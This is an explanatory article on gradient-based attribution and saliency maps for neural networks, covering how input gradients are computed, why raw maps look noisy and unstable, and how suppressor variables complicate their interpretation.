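# Gradient-based input attribution in neural networks: how saliency methods work and why they are noisy and unstable

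## What does a gradient attribution measure, and how is it computed?

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. Each method differentiates the network's output with respect to its input and converts the result into a score, called an attribution, for every input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph, a token (a word or word fragment) in a text, or a measurement in a patient's record. A saliency map is an image that shows these attributions arranged in the shape of the input. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists half a dozen other names for it, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map.

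People want such maps because a network with millions of weights gives an answer without a reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, name healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where this matters. They also cite a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Such a classifier can do well on test photographs that share the same bias, but a map that highlighted the snow instead of the animal would reveal that it relied on the background.

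### The classifier and its input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one per feature, and returns a score for each class. That score is the logit of the class. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A neural network computes its logits by passing the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant called a bias to each sum, and applies an activation function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

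Let f be one output of the network, usually the logit of the predicted class. The input gradient ∇f(x), or raw gradient, is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each feature, at the input x. Its meaning comes from the first-order approximation

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

where δ is a small change to the input and the dot stands for multiplying feature by feature and adding up. If ∂f/∂xᵢ is 2, then raising feature i by 0.01 and leaving the rest alone raises the output by about 0.02. The approximation licenses statements of this kind and little more. It allows a ranking of features by their effect per unit of change, which makes sense for pixels, since they share a scale, and much less sense for a patient's age and blood pressure. It does not license a statement about what would happen if a feature were absent, because removing a feature is rarely a small change.

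A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, in which case it copies that input; otherwise it outputs zero. While the set of active units stays the same, each output of the network is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of active units form a linear region. The gradient is constant within a region, so the linear approximation is exact there, but the gradient can jump at the boundary with another region. The derivative may not exist on the boundary itself, so software uses a convention, which *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives as a ReLU slope of 0 at 0.

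### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two input features and two ReLU units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (1, 0.5), the first unit's sum is 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the second unit's is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both are positive, so both units are active and the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. This calculation from input to output is called the forward pass.

Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time back to the input. The output rises by 1 for each unit of increase in the first ReLU and falls by 1 for each unit of increase in the second. Both ReLUs are active, so these slopes pass through unchanged; an inactive ReLU would send back zero. The last step multiplies the slopes by the input weights and adds the results for each feature. Feature x₁ enters the first ReLU with weight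 2 and the second with weight 1, which gives 1·2 + (−1)·1 = 1. Feature x₂ enters with weights 1 and −1, which gives 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. The input gradient at (1, 0.5) is therefore (1, 2). In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write each partial derivative of a general network as a sum over all paths from the feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. This network has two paths per feature. A deep image classifier has far too many to list, but backpropagation computes their sum without listing them.

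The two units divide the plane into four linear regions:

| Active units | Where | f equals | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | (1, 2) |
| first only | 2x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ < x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (2, 1) |
| second only | 2x₁ + x₂ < 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) |
| neither | 2x₁ + x₂ < 1 and x₁ < x₂ | 0 | (0, 0) |

Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 keeps the input in the first row, and the output rises from 1 to 1.1, as the gradient predicts. Lowering x₁ to 0.4 moves the input into the second row, where the output is 0.3 instead of the predicted 0.4. The feature with the larger derivative also changes between regions, from x₂ in the first row to x₁ in the second.

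One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all features, however many there are. The direct alternative is to alter one feature at a time and run the network again after each change, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. Ancona and colleagues note that methods that alter features can take hours for a single image. Wang and colleagues give convenience as one reason for studying gradients, because any trained network already supports the backward pass and can be explained without changing the model.

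### From explanation vectors to saliency maps

Researchers used gradients to explain single predictions before applying them to deep image classifiers. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined the explanation vector of an input as the gradient of the predicted class probability at that point. The sign of each entry gives the direction in which the prediction would move if that feature increased slightly, and the size gives the strength of the effect. (The paper's multiclass definition differentiates the probability that the predicted class is wrong, which reverses the signs.) Most earlier methods ranked features for a whole data set, so the effects of a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others could cancel out.

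Baehrens and colleagues applied their method mainly to drug discovery, where chemists modify a promising compound and want to know which change would make that particular molecule less harmful. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model that is not a neural network, to predict whether a compound causes mutations, and then examined its gradients. For most molecules that contain an epoxide, a chemical group known to cause mutations, the derivative for that group was positive. For steroids that contain an epoxide, it was almost always just below zero. Toxicologists had already established that steroids are immune to this effect, so the gradients had recovered a local exception that an overall ranking would have hidden. This is good evidence that gradients can be informative, although this model was smooth and its features were chemically meaningful, unlike pixels.

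Baehrens and colleagues also stated two limits of the gradient. First, it describes the model, which "may or may not capture the true situation", so if the model is wrong, the gradient accurately describes its wrong behaviour. Second, the gradient can be zero where the model is most certain. In their example, a cluster of points of one class lies between two clusters of another. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero even though the horizontal position decides the class. This is a case of saturation, in which a feature has changed the output but the function is flat at the current input.

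Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers, and many later papers start from their version. In a linear model, the score of an image is a weighted sum of its pixels plus a bias, so they took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they used its first-order approximation around the given image, with the gradient in place of the weights. Small changes to the pixels with the largest derivatives affect the score most, and they wrote that "one can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location".

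That last step is an expectation that does not follow from the mathematics. Simonyan and colleagues gave it some support by using the maps to draw bounding boxes for a 2013 object-localisation contest. Their system, which was not trained to localise objects, had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was. The maps therefore carry information about where objects are. But a separate colour-segmentation step filled in each object's outline from the brightest pixels, and the contest measured where the object was, which may not be where the network found its evidence.

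### Choices between the gradient and the picture

The input gradient of a photograph is a list of signed numbers, three for each pixel. Turning it into a picture requires several decisions, each of which can change what a viewer concludes.

A saliency map can keep the gradient's sign or discard it. Simonyan and colleagues displayed absolute values, so a pixel that supports the class when brightened looks the same as one that counts against it. In the third region of the small network, for example, the gradient (−1, 1) becomes (1, 1). Ancona and colleagues omitted this kind of map from their comparison for that reason. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the better choice depends on the data. In MNIST, where handwritten digits are always white on black, a positive derivative marks support for the digit. In ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, absolute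 values gave clearer pictures, perhaps because the sign there depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background give opposite signs for the same evidence.

Evidence from photographs is consistent with this. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained networks to switch to a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, so they knew which pixels had caused the switch. On all three of their image sets, plain gradients and two closely related methods located the pattern better with absolute values than with signed ones. However, a planted pattern is an unusual kind of evidence, and the task was only to locate it. A user who wants to know whether a region counts for or against a diagnosis still needs the sign.

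A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, which must be combined into a single score. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three. A pixel with derivatives 0.3, −0.3 and 0 then scores 0.3, whereas adding them would give 0 and leave the pixel dark in the saliency map.

Displaying the scores as brightness also requires choosing a scale. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that a scale wide enough to include them can leave the map almost entirely black. They recommend capping scores at the 99th percentile, which makes the rest of the map visible but hides how much larger the top 1% of scores were. Rescaling can also misrepresent small scores. For example, mapping the smallest score to 0 and the largest to 1 turns the gradient (1, 2) into (0, 1), so a feature with half the effect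 of the other appears to have none.

The remaining choice comes before any picture: whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the relation between the two. Differentiating the softmax gives

∇pₖ = pₖ (∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ)

so the gradient of a probability is the gradient of that class's logit minus an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities, and then scaled by pₖ. Suppose the small network supplies the logit of one class and the only other class has a logit fixed at 0. At (1, 0.5) the probability is 0.73 and its gradient is about (0.20, 0.39), the logit's gradient multiplied by 0.73 × 0.27. With the same slopes and a logit of 10, the multiplier would be about 0.00005: as the network becomes certain, the probability gradient fades away.

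With more classes, the logit and probability maps can differ in pattern as well as strength. Lerma and Lucas consider a feature that raises every logit at the same rate K. The logit map gives it the score K, which may be large, but the probability map gives it 0, because raising all logits equally changes no probability. Both scores are correct, because the logit gradient measures the feature's effect on the score for "dog", while the probability gradient measures its effect on "dog" relative to the alternatives.

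Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits, since a class probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason for a companion technique, which generates an image that maximises a class score. Lerma and Lucas lean towards probabilities because the training loss depends on them, but allow that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated. It derives the same kind of mixture for Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels, and treats the subtraction as a benefit because it removes regions that belong to a rival class. For plain gradients, the tests by Yang and colleagues were inconclusive. Logits located the planted pattern better, but results were mixed on the other measure, which checks whether repairing the highlighted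 pixels undoes the switch. A reader therefore needs to know which output a map comes from.

### Sensitivity and contribution

All of the maps so far display sensitivity, the effect of a tiny change in a feature. Many readers of a map want something else, namely how much of the output a feature accounts for, which is its contribution. Ancona and colleagues separate the two with a linear model of the capital C that two investments will yield in ten years:

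C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro returns far more in the second investment. If the investor has put 10,000 euros into the first and 100 into the second, the first contributes 10,500 euros to the final capital and the second 1,000. Both rankings are correct, but sensitivity is the one to use when deciding where to put the next euro, while contribution explains where the final capital came from. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores local attributions and contribution scores global attributions, though elsewhere in the field "global" usually refers to explanations of a whole model.

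The investment calculation generalizes to a method called gradient × input, which multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature. According to Ancona and colleagues, Shrikumar and co-workers first proposed it in 2016 to make maps sharper. The added sharpness is of doubtful value because, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, an edge in the photograph can appear in the product even where the gradient has none. They also note that any feature with the value 0 scores 0. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. If the programmer first subtracts the average pixel value, as is common, pixels of average brightness score 0 instead. Gradient × input therefore implicitly uses zero as its baseline, the reference input from which contributions are measured.

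For the small network at (1, 0.5), gradient × input gives (1·1, 2·0.5) = (1, 1). The two features get equal scores, although the output is twice as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. The scores sum to 2, but the output is 1, because f = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 in this linear region. The terms x₁ and 2x₂ are the two scores, and the −1 is the bias of the first unit, which belongs to neither feature.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output of every ReLU network equals the sum of gradient × input over the features plus the sum of gradient × bias over the biases. Here the first sum is 2 and the second is 1·(−1) = −1, which together give the output of 1. In a ReLU network without biases, the second sum is empty and gradient × input adds up exactly to the output. Doubling every feature in such a network doubles the output, so the output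 grows in a straight line from zero and its slope accounts for all of it. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the scores add up only when f is linear, which is too strict.

In practice the bias term is rarely small enough to ignore. Srinivas and Fleuret include in it the constants hidden in normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using stored averages. They found that these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases. A bias can also have no effect on the gradient. Adding 5 to the small network's output raises it from 1 to 6 at (1, 0.5), but the input gradient stays at (1, 2) and gradient × input stays at (1, 1).

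The gradient does not determine how to divide the −1 between the two features, and neither does removing them one at a time. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does setting x₂ to 0 instead. Each feature therefore appears to account for the whole output, which gives attributions of (1, 1) and the same excess.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the difficulty lies in the format of a saliency map. A measure of sensitivity should stay the same throughout a linear region, and a full account of contributions should carry enough information to recover the output. They prove that no map can do both for piecewise-linear functions in general. Even a linear model with n features has n weights and a bias, but a map holds only n numbers. Their own method scores the biases separately, so its explanation no longer fits into a single picture of the input without further approximation.

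## Why do raw gradient maps look like noise?

A raw gradient map of a photograph usually shows scattered bright pixels. Some fall on the object, but many lie on the background, and neighbouring pixels can differ widely in brightness. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, the map for a picture of a gazelle only roughly matches the parts a person would consider meaningful. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still describes such maps as noisy and cluttered.

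The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because it describes the map's appearance rather than measurement error. Backpropagation computes the derivatives exactly, up to rounding, and a second run on the same image gives the same map. Researchers measure the noisy appearance by spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness alternates across an image. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) averaged the frequency spectra of maps over 1,000 images. Maps from methods that send gradients back to the pixels had more power at high frequencies, meaning more fine detail, than maps from methods that alter the input and observe the output. Part of this gap arises because some methods that alter the input mask whole regions at once and can only produce smooth maps.

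Researchers have proposed five explanations for the noise:

- The scattered pixels matter to the network, and the map correctly reflects this.
- Important features are saturated, so they have small gradients and appear dark.
- Irrelevant features pass through the ReLU units, and their gradients accumulate on the way back to the input.
- The gradient jumps between linear regions, so its value at any single input is partly accidental.
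- Pooling and strided convolution, which shrink the image inside the network, add a fine pattern to the gradient.

Saturation can explain only part of the effect. It would darken parts of the object, but it would not make the derivatives large in an irrelevant background. At most, the background would stand out more once the map was rescaled to its brightest pixel.

A comparison in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) also counts against saturation as the main cause of the noise. It summarises the fine detail in a map by its average spatial frequency. In one image classifier, this was 0.390 for raw gradients and 0.396 for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to counter saturation. The comparison is imperfect because Integrated Gradients also multiplies by pixel values, which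 can add detail from the photograph.

### Do the scattered pixels matter to the network?

Smilkov and colleagues raised the possibility that the maps are accurate and that networks really base decisions on pixels scattered across the image. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* by adding a region that could not help the network. They generated one 10×10 patch of random pixel values and pasted it into the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. They then trained a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called filters across the image.

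Since the patch was the same in every image, it carried no information about the class. The network trained on the patched images reached 73.1% accuracy, against 74.6% for one trained on the originals. Yet the gradient inside the patch was consistently nonzero across the test images. Some of it remained even after Kim and colleagues discarded the smaller scores in each map. They concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful.

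Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the reader interprets the map. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 3 on a pixel whose value is always 0.5. Like a bias, the pixel adds 1.5 to every image's score, so it doesn't help distinguish between images. Its derivative is still correctly 3, because brightening the pixel would raise the score. Nothing in training pushes the model to remove the weight, since the pixel never varies. A convolutional network has even less opportunity to ignore a constant corner of the image, because it applies the same filters there as everywhere else. Only its later layers could learn to ignore the corner.

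A nonzero gradient does not by itself show that the network relies on a pixel. The derivative may be too small to matter over the pixel's range of values, or the pixel may raise the scores of all classes together. Showing reliance would require changing the patch and finding that the prediction changed, but this experiment measured only attributions. It also does not establish whether the scattered pixels in ordinary photographs matter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not make all noise irrelevant.

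Their next experiment did measure effects on the output. They marked the object and the background in 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class. They then blanked out activations (the outputs of units) at intermediate layers in random order, either on the object or on the background. After each step they recorded how far the logit of the correct class exceeded the largest other logit. Blanking out the object had the larger effect, so the background as a whole matters less, even though bright pixels cover it in the map. However, the experiment did not test whether the bright background pixels matter more than the dim ones beside them, as they should if the noise is meaningful.

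Kim and colleagues also tested individual pixels. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images, and plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels replaced. Replacing pixels in the order of a good ranking removes useful information early, so the area under this curve should be small. The area was 0.5568 for raw gradients and 0.5562 for a random ranking. The pixels with the largest gradients therefore held no more information about the class than randomly chosen ones, unless the new networks could recover the extra information from the remaining pixels. The original network may still have used the pixels with the largest gradients.

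### Irrelevant features and the backward pass

Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to irrelevant features that stay active in the forward pass. A pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if at least one path from it to the output consists entirely of active units. If the network filtered out irrelevant features by leaving their units inactive, background pixels would have no such path and would appear black. But in the network they inspected, background features seemed to be active about as often as object features. They judged this by eye and left the measurement to later work.

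Kim and colleagues then followed the gradient backward through Inception v4, a large classifier trained on ImageNet. Gradients on irrelevant regions were relatively small near the output but had grown into visible noise by the time they reached the pixels. They attribute this growth to backpropagation multiplying the gradient by another set of weights at every layer. But the gradients on the object go through the same number of multiplications, so something else must make the background gradients grow faster than the object's.

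Kim and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), removes small contributions at every layer before they can grow. It multiplies each unit's activation by the gradient arriving there, and lets the gradient through only if the product exceeds a threshold. In most of their visual comparisons, they set the threshold at the 98th percentile of each layer, so about 2% of the units let the gradient through. Finally, RectGrad multiplies the result by the pixel values and discards negative scores.

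In the small network from the previous section, the two ReLU units have activations of 1.5 and 0.5 at the input (1, 0.5). The gradients that arrive at them are 1 and −1, so the products of activation and gradient are 1.5 and −0.5. With a threshold of 0, RectGrad passes the gradient through the first unit and blocks it at the second unit, the one that lowers the output. The backward pass therefore yields (2, 1) instead of the true gradient (1, 2). Multiplying by the input gives (2, 0.5), so x₁ ranks first although the output is more sensitive to x₂.

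RectGrad placed less attribution than the raw gradient on the background and in the corner patch, even when Kim and colleagues also removed the smaller scores from the raw gradient maps to make them similarly sparse. In the pixel-replacement test, RectGrad scored 0.5385, only slightly better than the 0.5562 for random rankings. The clean maps are only weak evidence about the cause of the noise, since a rule that blocks nearly all units at every layer will produce a sparse map whatever the cause.

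### Jumps between linear regions

Smilkov and colleagues favoured a different explanation, that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with changes in the input too small to see. Even the small network behaves this way. If x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the output rises from 1.98 to 2.01, an increase of 1.5%. But the gradient changes from (1, 2) to (2, 1), so the brighter feature in the map changes from x₂ to x₁.

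The cause is the second ReLU unit, whose sum x₁ − x₂ falls from 0.01 to −0.01. Just before the boundary, this unit contributes only −0.01 to the output but (−1, 1) to the gradient. Just after, it contributes nothing to either. A unit's contribution to the gradient depends on the weights around it and on whether it is active, but not on how active it is. The gradient can therefore change a lot when a unit switches off, even if the output barely changes.

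To look for such jumps in a real image classifier, Smilkov and colleagues added random noise to a photograph, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and moved gradually from the original to the noisy copy. The two pictures looked identical, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed markedly relative to the largest derivative in the image. This evidence comes from one pixel in one photograph, and Smilkov and colleagues call their explanation for noisy maps a conjecture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the same explanation as its reason for averaging maps over noisy copies of an image.

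A map shows the gradient at only one input, so the conjecture explains the grain within a map only if the derivatives of neighbouring pixels jump separately. If they all jumped together, each map would still be smooth. For inputs whose neighbouring features are strongly correlated, as in photographs, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive that a network whose output changes more sharply has more fine detail in its gradient maps. The derivation approximates the network as linear around one sharp change, so it supports this link without proving it for every classifier. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) shows that differentiation itself also makes fine variation more prominent.

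### Shattered gradients

Deep networks can have very many of these jumps. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied them to find out why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient, which they call shattered, looked like white noise, in which the value at one point gives no information about the next.

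They explain this by counting the active paths whose weight products add up to the gradient. Suppose the network has L layers of N units, and its weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/N, a common choice at the start of training. The argument then has three steps:

1. If half the units in each layer are active, there are (N/2)^L active paths. The product along each path has mean 0 and variance (2/N)^L.
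2. Any two different paths differ in at least one weight, so their products are uncorrelated and the variances add up. The variance of the gradient is (N/2)^L · (2/N)^L = 1.
3. For two different inputs, only paths that are active at both contribute to the covariance. If a quarter of the units in each layer are active at both, there are (N/4)^L such paths, and the covariance is (N/4)^L · (2/N)^L = 1/2^L.

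Since both variances are 1, the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L. It is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one ten-millionth for 24.

If each unit switched on or off at random for each input, a quarter of the units would be active for both of two inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues found that this fraction holds on average in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer using their average and spread over a batch of inputs. Without it, the fraction grows with depth. Two nearly identical images also share more than a quarter of the units, but small differences in activation still build up with depth. If 95% of the units active for one image are also active for the other, the correlation between their gradients after L layers is 0.95^L, which is 0.29 for 24 layers and 0.08 for 50.

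Residual networks slow this decay. They add the input of each layer to its output through a skip connection, which creates paths that bypass many layers. Such paths cross few ReLU units and are more likely to be active at both inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the correlation for several designs, where β is a factor that scales each layer's output before the addition:

| Network | Correlation at depth L | At 100 layers |
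|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | practically 0 |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | practically 0 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, β = 0.1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.7 |

The approximation in the last two rows is accurate only when β²L is large. For β = 0.1 and 100 layers it would give 1, but the 0.7 matches the exact product from which Balduzzi and colleagues derived the approximation.

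These results apply to networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues confirmed the pattern with CIFAR-10 images and convolutional networks of up to 50 layers, but their analysis covers only the start of training, and they expect shattering to decrease afterwards. The theory shows that a deep ReLU network can have nearly unrelated gradients at different inputs, but not that a trained classifier does.

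Evidence that shattering explains the noise in trained networks is mixed. The fluctuating pixel gradient that Smilkov and colleagues plotted came from an ordinary trained classifier, which suggests that some instability survives training. But when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks of different depths, depth barely changed the amount of fine detail in the maps. Skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalisation increased the detail considerably. If shattering persisted through training and caused the grain, deeper networks should have had noisier maps. However, Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients across inputs, while Mehrpanah and colleagues measured detail within a map, and their standard networks were only three to five layers deep.

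### Pooling and strides

Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the fine detail to the operations that shrink the image inside a convolutional network. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, often 2×2. In the backward pass, the position that held that value receives the entire gradient and the others receive zero, which leaves isolated bright points. Average-pooling divides the gradient equally among all positions in the block, so it leaves no such points.

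Strided convolution has a similar effect. With a stride of 2, a filter moves two positions at a time, so a filter three positions wide covers every other position twice and the ones between them once. The backward pass adds up more terms at the positions covered twice, which can produce a checkerboard pattern.

To test this explanation, Muzellec and colleagues measured the gradient at every layer of ResNet50, a residual network trained on ImageNet. Fine detail in the gradient increased sharply at each max-pooling operation, but much less in a version with average-pooling. VGG16, an older network without skip connections, behaved similarly. Moving its max-pooling window one position at a time instead of two reduced the fine detail, but moving it four positions instead of two made little difference.

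An untrained ResNet50 also showed almost the same profile. An untrained network has not learned to rely on anything, so a pattern it shares with the trained network cannot be a sign of learned evidence. The derivatives are still correct. If a value is not the largest in its block, changing it slightly has no effect on the block's max-pooling output. Once that value becomes the largest, the gradient jumps to its position. Max-pooling thus adds boundaries between linear regions, as ReLU units do.

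Pooling cannot fully explain the noise, because networks without it also have fine detail in their gradients. A vision transformer, for example, processes an image as a sequence of patches, with no max-pooling. On ImageNet, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an average frequency of 0.222 for the maps of a vision transformer, only about 16% lower than the 0.263 they measured for those of ResNet50.

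Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the fine detail is useful. They removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest in a first-order approximation to predict the output after a small change to the input. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, and was lower than when they shuffled the gradient or replaced it with zeros or random noise. They concluded that the high-frequency part is uninformative, but that depends on the change to the input. When a whole region becomes slightly brighter, the effects of the fine positive and negative derivatives largely cancel out, so removing them barely changes the prediction. If the change followed the same fine pattern as the derivatives, their effects would add up, and the filtered gradient would miss them.

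FORGrad, a remedy based on this result, filters the gradient with a cut-off chosen for each network and attribution method. The chosen cut-off maximises a faithfulness score, which compares how the prediction changes when pixels are added or removed in order of attribution. On new images, filtering raised the score of ResNet50's raw gradient maps from 0.18 to 0.28. On another measure, which checks whether random groups of pixels with higher scores matter more, the score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The fine detail therefore seems unnecessary for finding important regions, but these scores do not show that the network is insensitive to it.

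### Which explanations can be true together

Mehrpanah and colleagues see the fine detail as a sign of how the network works, while Muzellec and colleagues see it as an artefact to remove. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks in which a smooth curve replaced the sharp corner of the ReLU. Smoother curves produced maps with less fine detail, and in one comparison the average frequency fell by nearly half. They stopped training at a fixed accuracy to keep the comparison fair, but when they let it continue, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy. This would make sense if fine detail helps classification, but the smoother networks were also harder to train, which could explain part of the gap. The effect did not appear in a vision transformer, where a smooth activation function gave a slightly higher frequency than ReLU (0.248 against 0.239).

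The smoothing experiment cannot distinguish accurate sensitivity from jumps between linear regions, because a smoother activation function removes the jumps and also limits how sharply the output can respond to fine detail. The two explanations are compatible. The gradients (1, 2) at (1, 0.99) and (2, 1) at (1, 1.01) are both correct, but neither describes the output over a distance that crosses the boundary. The explanation by Kim and colleagues is compatible with both, because it concerns which pixels have an active path to the output, while jumps and pooling affect the size of the gradient that arrives along those paths. Saturation can also darken the object in the same map.

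Researchers disagree about whether the bright background pixels are evidence for the class. The patch experiment shows that a pixel can have a gradient without being evidence, and the untrained ResNet50 shows that part of the pattern comes from the architecture. A trained network could still use some of the scattered pixels, though. To find out for a particular photograph, we need to change those pixels by a realistic amount and compare the effect on the prediction with that of changing the same number of dim pixels.

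## Does a large gradient mark evidence the network relies on?

A bright pixel in a saliency map can lead a reader to any of three conclusions:

- The output would change if the pixel changed slightly.
- Removing the pixel would change the prediction.
- The pixel carries information about the class in the data.

A correct gradient measures only how the network's output responds to small changes in the input. Many users also assume that features with larger gradients matter more for the prediction than features with smaller ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*

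The second conclusion can be wrong whether the gradient is small or large. A saturated feature has a gradient near zero, but removing it may change the prediction. If removing a pixel means painting it black, then removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, even if its gradient is large. The third conclusion depends on the data as well as the network, so no calculation on the network alone can establish it.

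### Features that help without being informative

Suppose the class z is either 1 or −1. One instrument measures it with noise η, and a second instrument records only the noise:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The model f = x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and recovers z exactly, so it always gives the right class. If the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right class 69% of the time. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it carries no information about the class by itself but improves predictions by suppressing noise in another feature.

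The gradient of this model is (1, −1) everywhere, so a map of absolute values shows both features equally bright. A removal test also makes x₂ look important. When z = −1 and η = 3, the input is (2, 3) and the output is −1. Replacing x₂ with its average value of 0 raises the output to 2, which is the wrong class. The suppressor x₂ therefore matters in the first two senses but not in the third.

The size of the removal effect depends on how the feature is removed. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal method, which fills in reference values regardless of the other features, from a conditional method, which averages over values that are plausible given the remaining features. At (2, 3), the marginal method gives an output of 2. The conditional method averages over the noise values that could have produced x₁ = 2 and gives 0.46. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when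 the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent.

The same model can also fit data in which x₂ is informative. Suppose x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = −z + η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are independent noise terms of equal size. The best linear rule is again based on x₁ − x₂ and the gradient is again (1, −1), but now the two features are equally informative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the same weights can cancel noise in one data set and combine separate pieces of evidence in another.

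Ranking the features by gradient does not solve the problem, because a suppressor can have the largest gradient. If the second instrument records the noise at half strength, so that x₂ = η/2, the model needs x₁ − 2x₂ to cancel it, and the uninformative feature has twice the gradient of the informative one. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the ratio for the case where the noises in the two features are only partly correlated. If their correlation is c and their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

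w₂ / w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large.

Wilming and colleagues show that several other methods also give the suppressor a nonzero score. These include Integrated Gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input) and the common version of SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features).

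In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model can use age to correct the reading. A doctor who knows that age has no link to the disease might then reject an accurate model because its map highlights age. In photographs, the lighting or the weather could act as a suppressor.

### Turning weights into patterns

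Stefan Haufe and co-workers described this problem in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers train linear models on recordings from many sensors and want to know which sensors pick up the signal. The weights cannot show this, because a sensor that records only background activity may get a large weight for cancelling it elsewhere. Their remedy was to convert the weights w into a pattern a, which describes how each feature varies with the model's output:

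a = Cov(x, f) / Var(f) = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the first example, Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), since the class has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4. Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The output has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), and the suppressor scores zero.

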